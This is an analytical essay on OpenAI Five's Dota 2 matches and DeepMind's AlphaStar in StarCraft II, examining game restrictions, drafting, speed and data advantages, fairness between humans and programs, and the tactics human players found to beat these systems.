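On 5 August, at an event called the Benchmark, OpenAI Five played a team of five people who ranked in the top 0.05% of players. Four of the five had played professionally. The program won the first two games in 22 and 25 minutes, about half the usual length. For the third, the audience deliberately gave it a bad set of heroes. Before that game began, the program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9%, and it lost after 36 minutes.

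The opponents at The International were much stronger. Brazil's paiN Gaming was one of the 18 best teams in the world, though it had already been eliminated from the tournament, and the Chinese players had won an average of about a million dollars each in their careers. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) judged that the program had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games, which lasted 52 and 46 minutes.

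The program may have lost because the rules had just changed. A courier is a unit that carries items from the shop to a team's heroes. At the Benchmark, each hero had its own courier, which could not be killed. The couriers constantly supplied healing items, so the program's heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have to retreat, and this became its characteristic style. Many spectators complained that this was not real Dota 2. OpenAI switched to the normal rule, one courier per team that enemies can kill, and the program had only about six days to train with it before The International.

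OpenAI did not believe that the courier had caused the losses, and the other results support this. The program had already lost 2–1 to Team Secret in private two weeks earlier, under the old rule, and it later beat four professional teams with a single courier. It was probably not strong enough yet. It also did not help that its developers repeatedly changed the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, in the last few days before the event. Berner and colleagues later counted this among the project's "bloopers".

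OpenAI attributed the improvement after August mainly to eight times more training. The version that played OG won 99.9% of its games against the version from The International, although both played under the latest rules, which favoured the newer version. But three days after The International, OpenAI had doubled the size of the network's memory, which raised the number of weights from 44 million to 157 million. It also gave the network more information and new actions, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from longer training rather than from these changes.

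*AI beats e-sports world champions for the first time* (Landi, 2019) reported OpenAI Five's win over OG at a live event in San Francisco. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG chose unusual heroes and tactics for the first game, hoping to exploit the program's supposed inability to deal with randomness. The game was close early on, and the program's estimate of its chances of winning dropped after OG killed several of its heroes around the fifth minute. But OpenAI Five kept winning the large team fights. Around the 18th minute it killed three of OG's heroes in a row, and its estimate rose to 95%. It won after 38 minutes and took the second game in 21.

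Two games alone are weak evidence, since a team no stronger than its opponent would win 2–0 a quarter of the time. The 12 consecutive wins since October are much better evidence, because such a team would win 12 in a row only about once in 4,000 attempts. OG was also no longer clearly the best team. Irpan (2019), writing the day after the match, noted that one ranking placed it 11th. He did not think this mattered, because earlier systems had improved from semi-professional to professional level mostly through more training, and he expected OpenAI Five to be able to beat the top teams too. OG's captain, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, thought his team would win at least one game out of five and would win very reliably if it could play 50.

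### Which rules OpenAI removed, and when it restored them

OpenAI began with a much simplified game and added parts of it over time. The table shows the main restrictions at each stage.

| | June 2018 | Benchmark, 5 August 2018 | The International, August 2018 | OG match, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero pool (of more than 100) | 5, the same for both teams | 18 | 18 | 17 |
| Hero selection | None | Draft, except in game three | A third party set the line-ups | Draft |
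| Couriers | Five that cannot die | Five that cannot die | One that can die | One that can die |
| Wards, Roshan and invisibility | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Bottle and Divine Rapier (items) | Banned | Banned | Not yet supported | Supported |
| Summoned units and illusions | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The changes between June and August were important for the game's strategy. Wards, for example, reveal part of the map, and PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bots remove 'significant' match restrictions* explains that they also help a team find out when its opponents are trying to kill Roshan. OpenAI said many commentators had expected such additions to take another year. It also lifted its ban on four lesser items at that point, but still banned Scan, an ability that detects hidden enemies.

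OpenAI added Bottle in October 2018 and Divine Rapier in November. Berner and colleagues list only two restrictions remaining by April 2019, a limited hero pool and a ban on items that let a player control several units at once. The ban included illusions, which are copies of a hero controlled by the same player. OpenAI banned these items to avoid the technical work of letting the network control more than one unit per hero. Upcomer's *OpenAI Five defeat Dota 2 champions OG in showmatch* confirms both restrictions for the OG match.

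Scripts, rather than the network, controlled some parts of the game that the rules allowed. They decided which items to buy, in what order to improve a hero's abilities, which items to keep ready for use, and where to send the courier. Human players make these decisions during the match and can adapt them to their opponents, while OpenAI Five followed a fixed plan for each hero. Berner and colleagues thought the program could have become stronger by learning these decisions, but saw no need for this once it had reached superhuman performance. The scripts were therefore a handicap to the program's strength, but they count against the claim that it learned the whole game.

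### Choosing the heroes

In professional matches, the two teams take turns picking heroes in a process called the draft. The choice matters because each hero works well with some teammates and badly against some opponents.

OpenAI Five's training games used random heroes, so it did not learn to draft by practising. From June 2018, however, the network had an extra output that predicted the probability of winning. At the start of a game, almost the only thing that varies is the heroes, so the prediction at that point measures how good the match-up is. OpenAI computed this for every possible match-up and used minimax search to draft. On each turn, the search picked the hero with the best guaranteed outcome, assuming that the opponent would reply with the picks that hurt OpenAI Five most.

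The program estimated that the draft gave it a large advantage. OpenAI (2018) reported that its predicted chance of winning the first Benchmark game was 95% after the draft, although human observers thought the match-up was about even. Against OG, the estimate rose from 53% to 65% after OG's first pick. These probabilities come from games between copies of the program, so they reflect how well it used each hero. For example, it rated Earthshaker lower than professionals do because it had trouble with the shape of one of his abilities. A human team with different strengths could do better with a given line-up than the program predicted.

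This method works only with a small pool. With n heroes, the number of possible match-ups between two teams of five is

C(n, 5) × C(n − 5, 5),

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five heroes from n.

| Hero pool | Possible teams | Possible match-ups |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (OG match) | 6,188 | 4,900,896 |
| 18 (Benchmark) | 8,568 | about 11 million |
| 117 (full game) | about 168 million | about 2.2 × 10^16 |

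The full game, with 117 heroes, has about 4.6 billion times as many match-ups as the 17-hero version OG played. A computer that evaluated a million match-ups per second would need five seconds for the 17-hero pool and about 700 years for the full one. Irpan pointed out that OpenAI's approach would break down with a full pool and would have to be replaced by a learned method, though he was sure that this was possible.

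### Would a larger hero pool have been feasible?

OpenAI acknowledged in June 2018 that its limited set of heroes made the game "very different" from Dota 2 at the highest level, though it thought the game differed less from ordinary public matches. When OpenAI Five played OG, the pool still contained less than 15% of the game's heroes. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the small pool OpenAI Five's major limitation. (MOBA, or multiplayer online battle arena, is Dota 2's genre.) *Which Heroes to Pick?* (2020) argues that any complete program for such games must be able to draft heroes.

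The restriction affected more than the draft. Professionals spend their careers playing the full game and have little reason to practise a 17-hero version, while OpenAI Five had trained on little else. OG's knowledge of the other 100 heroes didn't help in this match. Irpan also regretted the restriction because he had hoped that AI would discover strategies professionals had overlooked, as it had in Go, and strategies that work with 17 heroes might fail in the full game.

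OpenAI responded that adding more heroes would have required more training but no new method. Berner and colleagues tested this by training small versions of the system with hero pools of different sizes. Early training was about 20% slower with 80 heroes than with 17, and they concluded that a full-scale run would probably reach a similar level with about 20% more time. A program that learns at 80% of the speed would actually need 25% more time.

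This experiment is weaker evidence than the small slowdown suggests. It covered only the early stages of training, at about an eighth of Rerun's scale, and the slowdown could grow as the program improves. To compare the runs fairly, the researchers tested every version in games with the same five heroes. The results therefore show how much practising with 80 heroes slowed the program's progress with those five, but they give little evidence of how well it played the other 75.

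After The International, OpenAI had also spent several weeks training the real system with up to 25 heroes. The program reached about the 95th percentile of players with the new heroes and was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level by April. OpenAI went back to the smaller pool and dropped Lich, whose abilities Valve had changed, leaving 17 heroes. It had not investigated why progress was slow, but suggested that the network might be too small, that the training games might need better matching of opponents, or that new heroes might need more time to catch up with those the program had already mastered. It considered these problems solvable.

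The last suggestion could explain why the two results differ. In the small experiment, the program learned all 80 heroes together from the beginning, so every hero's opponents were equally inexperienced. In the real system, the program had to learn each new hero against opponents with thousands of years of practice, and may have lost too often to learn much.

Work on another game supports OpenAI's belief that a larger hero pool was possible, though it required changes to the training method. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents a program that plays *Honor of Kings*, a similar five-against-five game popular in China, with a pool of 40 heroes. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers first trained networks on fixed line-ups, using human data to keep the teams balanced. They then combined what these networks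 had learned into a single network, and finally trained it with random line-ups. The program could therefore learn the heroes in small groups before handling all of them together. A pool of 40 allows about 214 billion match-ups, some 44,000 times as many as OpenAI Five's pool, but it is still less than half of the heroes in *Honor of Kings*.

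## Did speed and direct access to game data decide the matches?

Speed probably played a large part in AlphaStar's wins over MaNa in December 2018 and a much smaller part in its results on the ladder. In the fights against MaNa, AlphaStar issued useful commands faster than professionals seem able to. DeepMind then limited the ladder agents to a camera view and a stricter speed limit, and they still reached Grandmaster, though not the level of the best professionals. OpenAI Five had a fast reaction time and an exact view of everything its team could see, and its matches don't show how well it would have done without these advantages.

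### What the systems received and sent

To give an order, a StarCraft professional first selects units by dragging a box around them or pressing a key previously assigned to a set of units, called a control group. The player then clicks on a target and may miss it in a crowded fight.

AlphaStar received a list of up to 512 units and buildings instead of a picture. Each entry included the unit's position, its exact health and energy, and the time until it could attack again. The list left out enemy units that fog of war would have hidden from a human. But Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that it included facts that humans must infer or remember, such as an enemy unit's armour upgrades, or units hidden behind others. AlphaStar also sent its commands as data, so it did not have to aim a mouse and could not press the wrong key.

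OpenAI Five worked in a similar way. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a paper on fairness in matches between humans and AI, explains that the program always had the health and attack strength of every unit in sight, while a human would have to click on the units one by one to get this information. To use an ability, the program specified the ability, the target, an offset from the target and a delay of one to four frames, where a human has to press a key and make an imprecise mouse movement.

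The AlphaStar agents of December 2018 also did not have to move a camera. This saved them actions and made it easier to control units in several places at once, which Korzekwa thought AlphaStar did very effectively against MaNa.

### Why average APM misleads

When DeepMind announced the December wins, it argued that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not faster clicking. AlphaStar had averaged 277 actions per minute (APM), compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took about 350 milliseconds on average to turn an observation into an action. Five days later, DeepMind added to the post that TLO's figure was so high because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective APM, which leaves out commands that do nothing useful, were sometimes higher than either player's.

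Average actions per minute (APM) include useless actions as well as useful ones. In his replay analysis of September 2019, Korzekwa examined the second game against MaNa, in which AlphaStar averaged 180 APM and MaNa 270. Over five-second periods, AlphaStar peaked at 495 and MaNa at 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders, possibly to warm up his fingers. AlphaStar reached its peak during the fight that probably won it the game, when it kept its army together, targeted the weakest enemy units, lifted others off the ground to disable them, and still gave a few orders at its own base.

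To see how much pointless clicking raises actions per minute (APM), Korzekwa played two games against the built-in AI, one normally and one with as many extra clicks as he could manage. His average APM rose from 50 to 130 with the extra clicks, and he did about equally well in both games.

Even the useful actions of fast human players are often easy to perform. Korzekwa describes ten seconds in which Serral, then one of the best players in the world, made 100 actions, a rate of 600 APM. About a third of them were repeats of an order to turn larvae into fighting units, which a player can give by holding down a key. A hundred separate, precisely aimed clicks would be much harder.

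Average APM also doesn't measure when the actions happen. According to DeepMind's researchers, the December agents could take no more than 600 APM over any 5 seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over a minute. An agent could therefore act slowly during quiet periods, take 50 actions in five seconds of fighting, and still have a lower average for the minute than a professional.

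### Korzekwa's replay analysis

Korzekwa therefore compared speeds in combat. He asked users of a StarCraft forum which professionals were exceptionally fast and found 51 replays of those players' tournament games. Some were too old to open, and others repeated players, maps or race pairings he already had. He analysed 15 of the replays, plus AlphaStar's five wins over MaNa.

He used a program that reads replays to calculate each player's APM in five-second blocks. For each player, he recorded the three highest peaks in the game and watched the replay to judge whether the player was mainly fighting at those moments. He then added two to four blocks that were mainly combat.

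| Five-second APM | Professionals against each other | AlphaStar against MaNa |
|---|---|---|
| Common peaks outside combat | 550 to 600 | not the source of its wins |
| Common peaks in combat | 200 to 350 | over 400 on 14 occasions, over 500 on 6 |
| Lowest combat peak of a player who won | 215 | just under 500 |

A few human combat peaks were higher than 350 actions per minute (APM), but the players were then also ordering new units or clicking repeatedly on the same spot. Korzekwa was not confident that any human exceeded 400 to 450 APM in combat alone. AlphaStar exceeded that range with perfect accuracy and no wasted clicks. He concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to substantially influence the matches, and that AlphaStar probably won through speed.

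He also listed weaknesses in the analysis. He isn't an expert player, and his judgement of what counted as combat was subjective. The replay program seemed to misplace events by a few seconds, a large error for five-second blocks. The block length was arbitrary, and a few forum users had chosen the players. This last problem probably makes his conclusion safer, because selecting fast players should raise the human figures.

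A more important limitation is that the analysis compares speeds and does not show how AlphaStar would have done if it had been slower. A slower version might still have won some of the five games, since much greater speed was not enough for bots to beat Song Byung-gu in 2017.

Another analysis claimed much higher speeds. According to *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it found more than 1,000 APM over five-second periods and more than 1,500 for fractions of a second. At 1,000 APM, AlphaStar would have taken 83 actions in five seconds, but its limit was 50. These two numbers may not be comparable, because the game's own counter can record a single AlphaStar command as up to three actions.

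One can also reasonably argue that AlphaStar's speed was a legitimate skill. MaNa's fingers were fast enough for 615 APM, so professionals are probably slowed in a fight partly by the time they need to choose the next useful action. A program that decides faster is better at a central part of the game, just as a fast thinker is better at speed chess. But after deciding, a human must still find the unit and click on it, which also takes time. Vinyals and colleagues gave another reason to limit speed, which is that Blizzard designed StarCraft II for players with human reactions, so a much faster player changes the nature of the game. For example, a type of unit that normally loses to another can win if a player controls each one individually.

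### The limits on the ladder agents

For the ladder, DeepMind worked out new limits with professional players and Blizzard employees. The table compares them with the earlier ones.

| | December 2018 agents | Ladder agents |
|---|---|---|
| View | full details of all visible units on the map | full details of enemy units only inside the camera's view, and little more than position outside it |
| Speed limit | 600 APM over 5 seconds, 300 over a minute | 22 agent actions in any 5 seconds |
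| Delay | about 350 milliseconds from observation to action | about 110 milliseconds to process an observation, and 370 on average between observations |

The ladder rule amounts to 264 agent actions a minute (22 × 12). This can't be compared directly with a human's APM because, according to DeepMind, one agent action consists of selecting units, choosing an ability and choosing a target, which the game counts as up to three actions. The limit could therefore allow up to 792 APM as the game counts it (264 × 3). Moving the camera also used up an agent action, although the game does not count camera movements.

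The figure of 792 appears higher than the December limit of 600, although DeepMind described the new limit as stricter. The December limit probably counted agent actions too, in which case the number allowed in five seconds fell from 50 to 22. This would also explain how an outside analyst could have measured more than 1,000 APM in December.

The rule limits only the total number of actions in each five-second period, so AlphaStar could still bunch them at the critical moment. Vinyals and colleagues published the effective APM of the final agents and of human players on the ladder, which gives a clearer picture of how AlphaStar played in practice than the rule does.

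| Race | Average, AlphaStar and humans | Exceeded 0.1% of the time, AlphaStar and humans | Maximum, AlphaStar and humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 and 174 | 487 and 671 | 571 and 873 |
| Protoss | 187 and 165 | 503 and 739 | 587 and 1,814 |
| Zerg | 211 and 205 | 655 and 1,259 | 823 and 4,166 |

Vinyals and colleagues emphasise that AlphaStar's peak action rates were much lower than those of humans. But this comparison has the same weakness as the averages that DeepMind published in January. One human peak was 4,166 actions per minute, or about 70 a second, which almost certainly comes from holding down a key because no human makes separate decisions that fast. The table also doesn't separate combat from the rest of the game. On average, AlphaStar took 3% more effective actions than the humans with Zerg and 13% more with Protoss.

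Replays that players shared of games against opponents they believed to be AlphaStar are better evidence that the new limit worked. Korzekwa looked at some of them, though less systematically than he had the December games. The highest peaks he saw were about 380 APM, outside combat. In December, AlphaStar had often exceeded 400 APM while fighting.

The delays also made AlphaStar's reactions roughly human. If it looked at the game every 370 milliseconds, it would take about 185 milliseconds on average to see an unexpected event and another 110 to act, or about 300 in total. The real average was probably longer because the gaps between looks varied, and some lasted several seconds. AlphaStar chose the length of each gap in advance, so it could be slow to notice an unexpected attack.

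### How much the limits cost AlphaStar

In September 2019, Korzekwa did not know whether AlphaStar could beat professionals at clearly human speeds. He thought it might be very difficult, or might take only a couple more weeks of training. For the AlphaStar paper, published the following month, DeepMind trained agents under different speed limits and tested them against a fixed group of other AlphaStar agents. It trained them in the smaller set-up that it used for its other ablations.

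| Speed limit, relative to the ladder agents | Agent actions per 5 seconds | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2 | 1,145 |
| 25% | about 5 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
| No limit | unlimited | 1,392 |

Halving the limit on how fast the agents could act lowered their rating by only 4 Elo points, a negligible drop. Even the agent limited to about two actions every five seconds would beat the game's elite bot, rated 603, about 80% of the time. Raising the limit made the agents weaker, which surprised Vinyals and colleagues. They suggested that faster agents spend more of their training perfecting unit control and less learning varied strategies.

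This is good evidence that AlphaStar's strength on the ladder did not depend on playing close to its speed limit. It is weaker evidence about games against humans, because the test opponents were also AlphaStar agents. A human who attacks in three places at once might trouble a half-speed agent more than those opponents did. The training runs were also short, and a faster agent might have benefited from its speed with longer training.

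The camera probably mattered more. When DeepMind tested agents that had only imitated humans, those that didn't have to use a camera won 96% of games against the elite bot, and those that did won 87%, so the camera roughly tripled their losses.

The camera agent of January 2019 gives conflicting evidence. After seven days of training, it was rated above 7,000 on DeepMind's internal leaderboard, almost as high as an agent without a camera. DeepMind took this as a sign that the full-map view had not decided the December matches. But that rating came from games against other agents, and the camera agent lost its only game against MaNa. Korzekwa noticed that it seemed less able to deal with events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its army. He suspected that the camera and the short training were the main reasons for the loss, though he could not rule out that the agents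 had always had weaknesses that MaNa had learned to exploit. The short training could explain much of the loss. The agents that beat TLO had trained for about as long as the camera agent, and they lost 94% of their training games against the agents that beat MaNa.

The ladder agents were probably weaker than the December agents. Under the rating model, the final Protoss agent would win about 46% of its games against TLO playing his own race, the Terran agent about 31% and the Zerg agent about 19%. The new limits may have caused some of the decline, but the ladder agents also had to learn three races and several maps, and they could not switch to a different agent after each game.

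### What the professionals said

TLO advised DeepMind on the limits and wrote a statement for the AlphaStar paper. The ladder agents felt very different to him from those he had played in December. He considered their control excellent and precise but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve, and playing them felt "very fair". He also noticed that AlphaStar sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places at once, which he thought made it more human.

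The other two professionals whom DeepMind quoted were also positive. MaNa said the limits on actions and the camera made for compelling games, although he could still spot weaknesses. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer said AlphaStar had the reflexes and speed of the best professionals but a style entirely its own.

These men understood the game far better than most of AlphaStar's critics, and TLO had played both versions. But none was independent, since TLO is a co-author of the paper and DeepMind thanked all three for their advice. Their statements are good evidence that the most obvious unfairness of December had gone, but weaker evidence that no important advantage remained. AlphaStar could still select any set of its units anywhere on the map, more flexibly than humans can with control groups, and could target places outside its camera more accurately than humans. Vinyals and colleagues said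 that it did not seem to exploit these abilities, because it had learned from human play.

### OpenAI Five's reactions and view of the map

OpenAI Five acted every 0.133 seconds, so each hero could take at most 450 actions a minute. It received data at once on everything its team could see, while a human has to move the camera to look at a fight elsewhere.

In the summer of 2018, OpenAI slowed the reaction time of its Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, from 80 milliseconds to about 200. It reported no sign that this had changed how the program played, and it attributed the program's strength more to teamwork than to reflexes. This was an observation about the program's style, not a controlled test like DeepMind's, and it did not measure how the program would do against professionals if its reactions were even slower.

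A reaction time of 200 milliseconds is hard for humans to match in a Dota 2 fight. People can press a button that quickly when they are waiting for one particular signal, but in a fight they must also notice the right signal among many, choose a response and aim it. Canaan and colleagues report that the AI researcher Mike Cook, who was broadly positive about the project, saw OpenAI Five interrupt enemy spells and combine its heroes' most powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for humans.

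Sharing one network and almost the same input may have helped this teamwork as much as fast reactions did, because human teammates have to tell each other which enemy to attack. According to Canaan and colleagues, a *Motherboard* article called the program's advantages "basically cheating" and compared it to a team with programmable mice and telepathy.

These advantages were not enough by themselves, because OpenAI Five had most of them when it lost at The International. But it also had them in all its wins over professionals, so we can't tell from those results whether it would have beaten OG with a camera, a mouse and slower reactions.

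### Can a match between a human and a program be fair?

Canaan and colleagues argue that no match between a human and a program can be completely fair. They start from the common idea that a contest is unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. These circumstances depend on the game. For example, physical strength should not matter in chess, but it is supposed to matter in weightlifting. They list seven ways in which a human and a program can differ, and the table applies this list to AlphaStar's ladder agents.

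| Dimension | What it compares | The ladder agents |
|---|---|---|
| Input | what each side sees | a camera, but exact data instead of a picture |
| Output | how each side acts, and how fast | limited speed, but no mouse and no misclicks |
| Experience | time spent playing | probably over a thousand years each |
| Knowledge | access to what others have learned | trained on 971,000 human games |
| Compute | processing power | one graphics card in a match, 384 TPUs for 44 days of training |
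| Psychology | fatigue, fear and other emotions | none, though opponents did not know they faced a program |
| Common sense | knowledge of the world outside the game | none, which favours humans |

Canaan and colleagues point out that people treat most of these differences as skill when two humans play. They praise a player who has studied more or who stays calm under pressure, but they may call the same advantages unfair in a machine. Each difference is also a matter of degree, and a developer who removed all of them would end up with something essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. Canaan and colleagues conclude that winning a single game can't establish that a program has human-level intelligence. They still see some value in such wins, and they expect researchers to reduce a program's advantages after its first success, as DeepMind did between December 2018 and the summer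 of 2019.

Some researchers see no problem with these advantages. Canaan and colleagues cite an argument that AlphaStar's developers wanted methods for solving real-world problems, so it was good that the program learned to make full use of its strengths. This is reasonable if the purpose is to build useful systems, but Korzekwa mainly wanted to know whether AI can match human judgement, and the argument does not help answer that question.

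The conclusion that perfect fairness is impossible seems right, but it applies to every match, so it can't distinguish a good comparison from a bad one. It is more useful to ask which differences would change the result if developers removed them. DeepMind's experiment suggests that a lower speed limit would have changed little for the ladder agents. But with only the few years of play that a human professional has, AlphaStar would almost certainly have been much weaker, since imitation alone had brought it only to the 84th percentile of players. Whether this extra experience makes its Grandmaster rank unfair depends on what the match is meant to measure. Players don't usually complain that an opponent has practised more, but somebody who wants to know how efficiently AI learns should count the extra experience heavily against AlphaStar.

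## What weaknesses did human players find after the showcase matches?

People found ways to beat all of these systems, usually by creating situations that were rare or absent in the program's training. Players beat OpenAI's one-against-one bot with a handful of tricks in August 2017. MaNa beat AlphaStar's camera agent in January 2019 by repeatedly raiding its base. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of more than 7,000 public games in April 2019, but one team beat it ten times in a row. How much these defeats matter depends on whether "beating" humans means winning an ordinary match or still winning after people have studied the program.

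### The one-against-one bot of August 2017

OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), published on 11 August, announced a bot that beat the world's top professionals one against one. Guinness World Records' *First computer to beat a Dota 2 world champion* dates the record to 10 August, when the bot beat Sumail Hassan, who had won The International in 2015. Successive versions of the bot won 27 of 30 games against six strong players in five days.

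OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) followed five days after the announcement and gave a much more candid account of the bot's weaknesses. The first of the three losses was to the professional Pajkatt, who bought a magic wand, a healing item, unusually early. He lured the bot into a fight, then healed himself. The bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played an opponent with an early wand because it trained only against item choices from a list of a few dozen that OpenAI had approved. OpenAI added Pajkatt's choice to the list and continued training.

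Sumail lost 6–0 to the 10 August version and called it unbeatable. He then won two of three games against the previous day's version, although it had beaten another top player, Arteezy, 10–0. Three games are a very small sample, but they suggest that a lopsided score against one professional does not reliably predict how a bot will do against another.

OpenAI then let people at The International try to beat the bot by any means. They played more than 1,000 games and found three tactics that worked.

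| Tactic | How it beat the bot |
|---|---|
| Creep pulling | The player made the bot's creeps chase him as soon as they appeared. Eventually dozens followed him around the map, and the bot's tower fell by attrition. |
| Orb of Venom and Wind Lace | These two items made the player much faster than the bot at the start, which allowed a quick first kill. He then needed only one more. |
| Early razes | The player killed the bot at the start by landing three to five razes, a spell that is hard to aim, in quick succession. |

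Several players rated 6,000 to 7,000 managed the raze tactic, when 58% of all Dota 2 players were rated below 3,000. The other two tactics relied more on knowing the trick than on skill. The bot trained against copies of itself, which never led a line of creeps around the map, so it was not prepared for a human who did. One visitor tried to distract the bot with a rush of couriers and failed. OpenAI did not report how many of the 1,000 games the visitors won, so it is unclear how often an average visitor could exploit the bot's weaknesses.

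Self-play did remove weaknesses that the bot discovered for itself. Two days before the show match, a new version kept losing health in the opening seconds, and OpenAI's staff considered going back to an older one. They then noticed that it was baiting copies of itself into attacking too aggressively. With more training, the copies learned to counter the tactic.

OpenAI thought it could counter the visitors' tricks the same way it had fixed the wand problem. It did not think this would be enough for the five-against-five game, which would need a system that could handle strange situations it had never seen.

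### MaNa's win over the camera agent

On 24 January 2019, during the broadcast that revealed the December results, MaNa played a live game against a new AlphaStar agent that had to move a camera. He won by harassment, repeatedly raiding its base with a small force instead of fighting its main army. AlphaStar tended to keep its army together and did not respond sensibly as the raids continued. Korzekwa called this a blatant failure to manage its units.

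Reporters disagreed about how much MaNa's win mattered. Vice wrote that it "felt like a footnote" after AlphaStar's ten wins, while Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* stressed that AlphaStar lost after DeepMind took away one of its superhuman advantages. One game can't settle this, because an agent that beat MaNa 80% of the time would still lose one game in five. How he won is therefore more informative than the fact that he won.

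Korzekwa considered three explanations: too little training, the new camera, and flaws that AlphaStar had always had.

The camera agent's short training probably mattered less than a comparison with similarly trained agents suggests. Agents that had trained for about as long lost nearly all their games to the ones that beat MaNa in December, but they had learned in a league that was just starting. The camera agent trained against the league that the earlier agents had already built, and DeepMind rated it almost level with an agent that had no camera.

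The agent reacted to the raids, so it had not simply failed to see them, and its difficulty was in deciding how to respond. The camera might seem a more natural explanation for a loss to harassment, because raids force a player to watch his base and his army at the same time, and this agent could see only one of them.

The third explanation is that AlphaStar always had flaws that any skilled player could find within a few games. Human professionals rarely have such obvious flaws, because opponents would exploit them in every tournament. MaNa had played AlphaStar five times and had five weeks to think about those games. AlphaStar had practised only against other agents' tactics. If none of those agents harassed as MaNa did, AlphaStar got no practice defending against such harassment, and its rating against them would not have shown the weakness.

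Korzekwa leaned towards the first two explanations, but the ladder games the following summer make the third more likely. The ladder agents had trained for weeks with a camera and still stuck to failing plans. This suggests that short training was not the main cause, but the camera still could have been, since the ladder agents used one too. A better test would have been for MaNa to try the same raids against one of the December agents.

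### OpenAI Five Arena

OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to the public from 18 to 21 April 2019, five days after the match against OG. OpenAI knew that clever strategies could beat its one-against-one bot and wanted to find out whether they could also beat the larger system. Irpan had predicted that somebody would find a "cheese" strategy, a surprise tactic that works only if the opponent doesn't know how to respond. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI switched off the program's learning for the event, so a team that found a winning method could keep using it.

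According to Berner and colleagues, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games, and OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them (99.4%), including 3,140 that the human team abandoned. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives 4,075 wins, which matches the total without the abandoned games. OpenAI Five won 99.0% of the games that teams played to the end (4,075 of 4,117). Most of the teams that quit were probably losing, so its win rate if every game had been finished would lie between 99.0% and 99.4%.

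Only 29 teams won a game, and together they won 42. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, was the first to win, after 459 games. The 29 teams won only 24% of their games, GamesBeat reports. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) adds that one team won ten of the 42 games, and that only three others won three games in a row.

The news site ONE Esports describes how the team with ten wins in a row played:

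- Its players avoided team fights and attacked along different parts of the map, a tactic known as split-pushing.
- They killed OpenAI Five's creeps before these reached their base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to destroy when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the program could not break in.
- They used invisibility to escape ambushes, and to attack buildings and leave again.
- They bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once OpenAI Five's ancient was exposed, they destroyed it before the program reacted properly.

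This plan took away OpenAI Five's main strength, large group battles. Berner and colleagues write that the program relied heavily on them, and that early versions fell far behind when opponents avoided them. The writer Gwern had noticed that it seemed to play much worse in slow games or whenever it was losing. Alpha Red's win lasted 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five's losses at The International had also been long games, while its wins against OG were shorter.

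The scripts were another weakness. OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, said that more training would not fix the scripted parts of OpenAI Five, but that the program could still learn to deal with invisibility. The two weaknesses may be connected, because a human team facing invisible heroes would buy more items that reveal them, while scripts decided what OpenAI Five bought.

This team won ten games in a row, which a team with an even chance in each game would do about once in a thousand attempts, so it had probably become a clear favourite. But the tactic was not easy to copy. The players who beat OpenAI Five had an average rating of 6,500, far above most of the public, and Brockman concluded that nobody had found the easy exploits that defeat hand-written bots. His conclusion is fair for those four days, but the average team played only two or three games, and OpenAI closed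 the Arena before others had much time to practise the winning team's method.

### Strange behaviour on the StarCraft ladder

In the summer of 2019, players on the European ladder began sharing replays of opponents they believed to be AlphaStar. One of these players was Lowko, a Dutch streamer in the Master League (the top 2% of players). According to Korzekwa, Lowko noticed his opponent behaving oddly near the end of a game, lifting its buildings into the air when it had clearly lost and flying workers into his base to fight. Lowko won, and the replay showed that the opponent had never used control groups, an omission Korzekwa had never seen in high-level play.

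Playing without control groups is a sign of a program, but it isn't a weakness, because AlphaStar could select any units directly. In other replays, opponents lost games by blocking the way into their own base with buildings, crowding their units into a dangerous bottleneck to reach an enemy in a strong position, or sticking to a plan after it had stopped working. Korzekwa compared the last mistake to the failure that MaNa had exploited, and noted that game-playing programs had shown similar flaws since the original StarCraft.

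This evidence is informal. Players shared dozens of replays, but they chose which to share and were only guessing that the opponent was AlphaStar. They were also more likely to suspect an opponent of being a program when it did something silly. The suspected accounts seemed to win 90 to 95% of their games early on, so AlphaStar usually beat people who played it only once, despite these mistakes.

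### Serral and other visitors at BlizzCon

At BlizzCon on 1 and 2 November 2019, visitors could play AlphaStar knowing it was an AI. Mamiit (2019), writing for Digital Trends, called it nearly impossible to beat, and the newsletter article *Take That, Humans!* describes people standing in line "to get walloped". Neither gives the number of games played. Most visitors were ordinary players, whom a Grandmaster-level program would be expected to beat.

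The most notable opponent was Joona "Serral" Sotala, the 2018 world champion, who lost 4–1. The best source for the score is TLO, who had worked with DeepMind on AlphaStar and posted about the games on Twitter. In a Team Liquid forum discussion (franzji 2019), one user wrote that all five games were Zerg against Zerg, but another pointed out that the games TLO had linked to involved Protoss. AlphaStar more likely played Protoss three times and the other two races once each, and lost as Terran.

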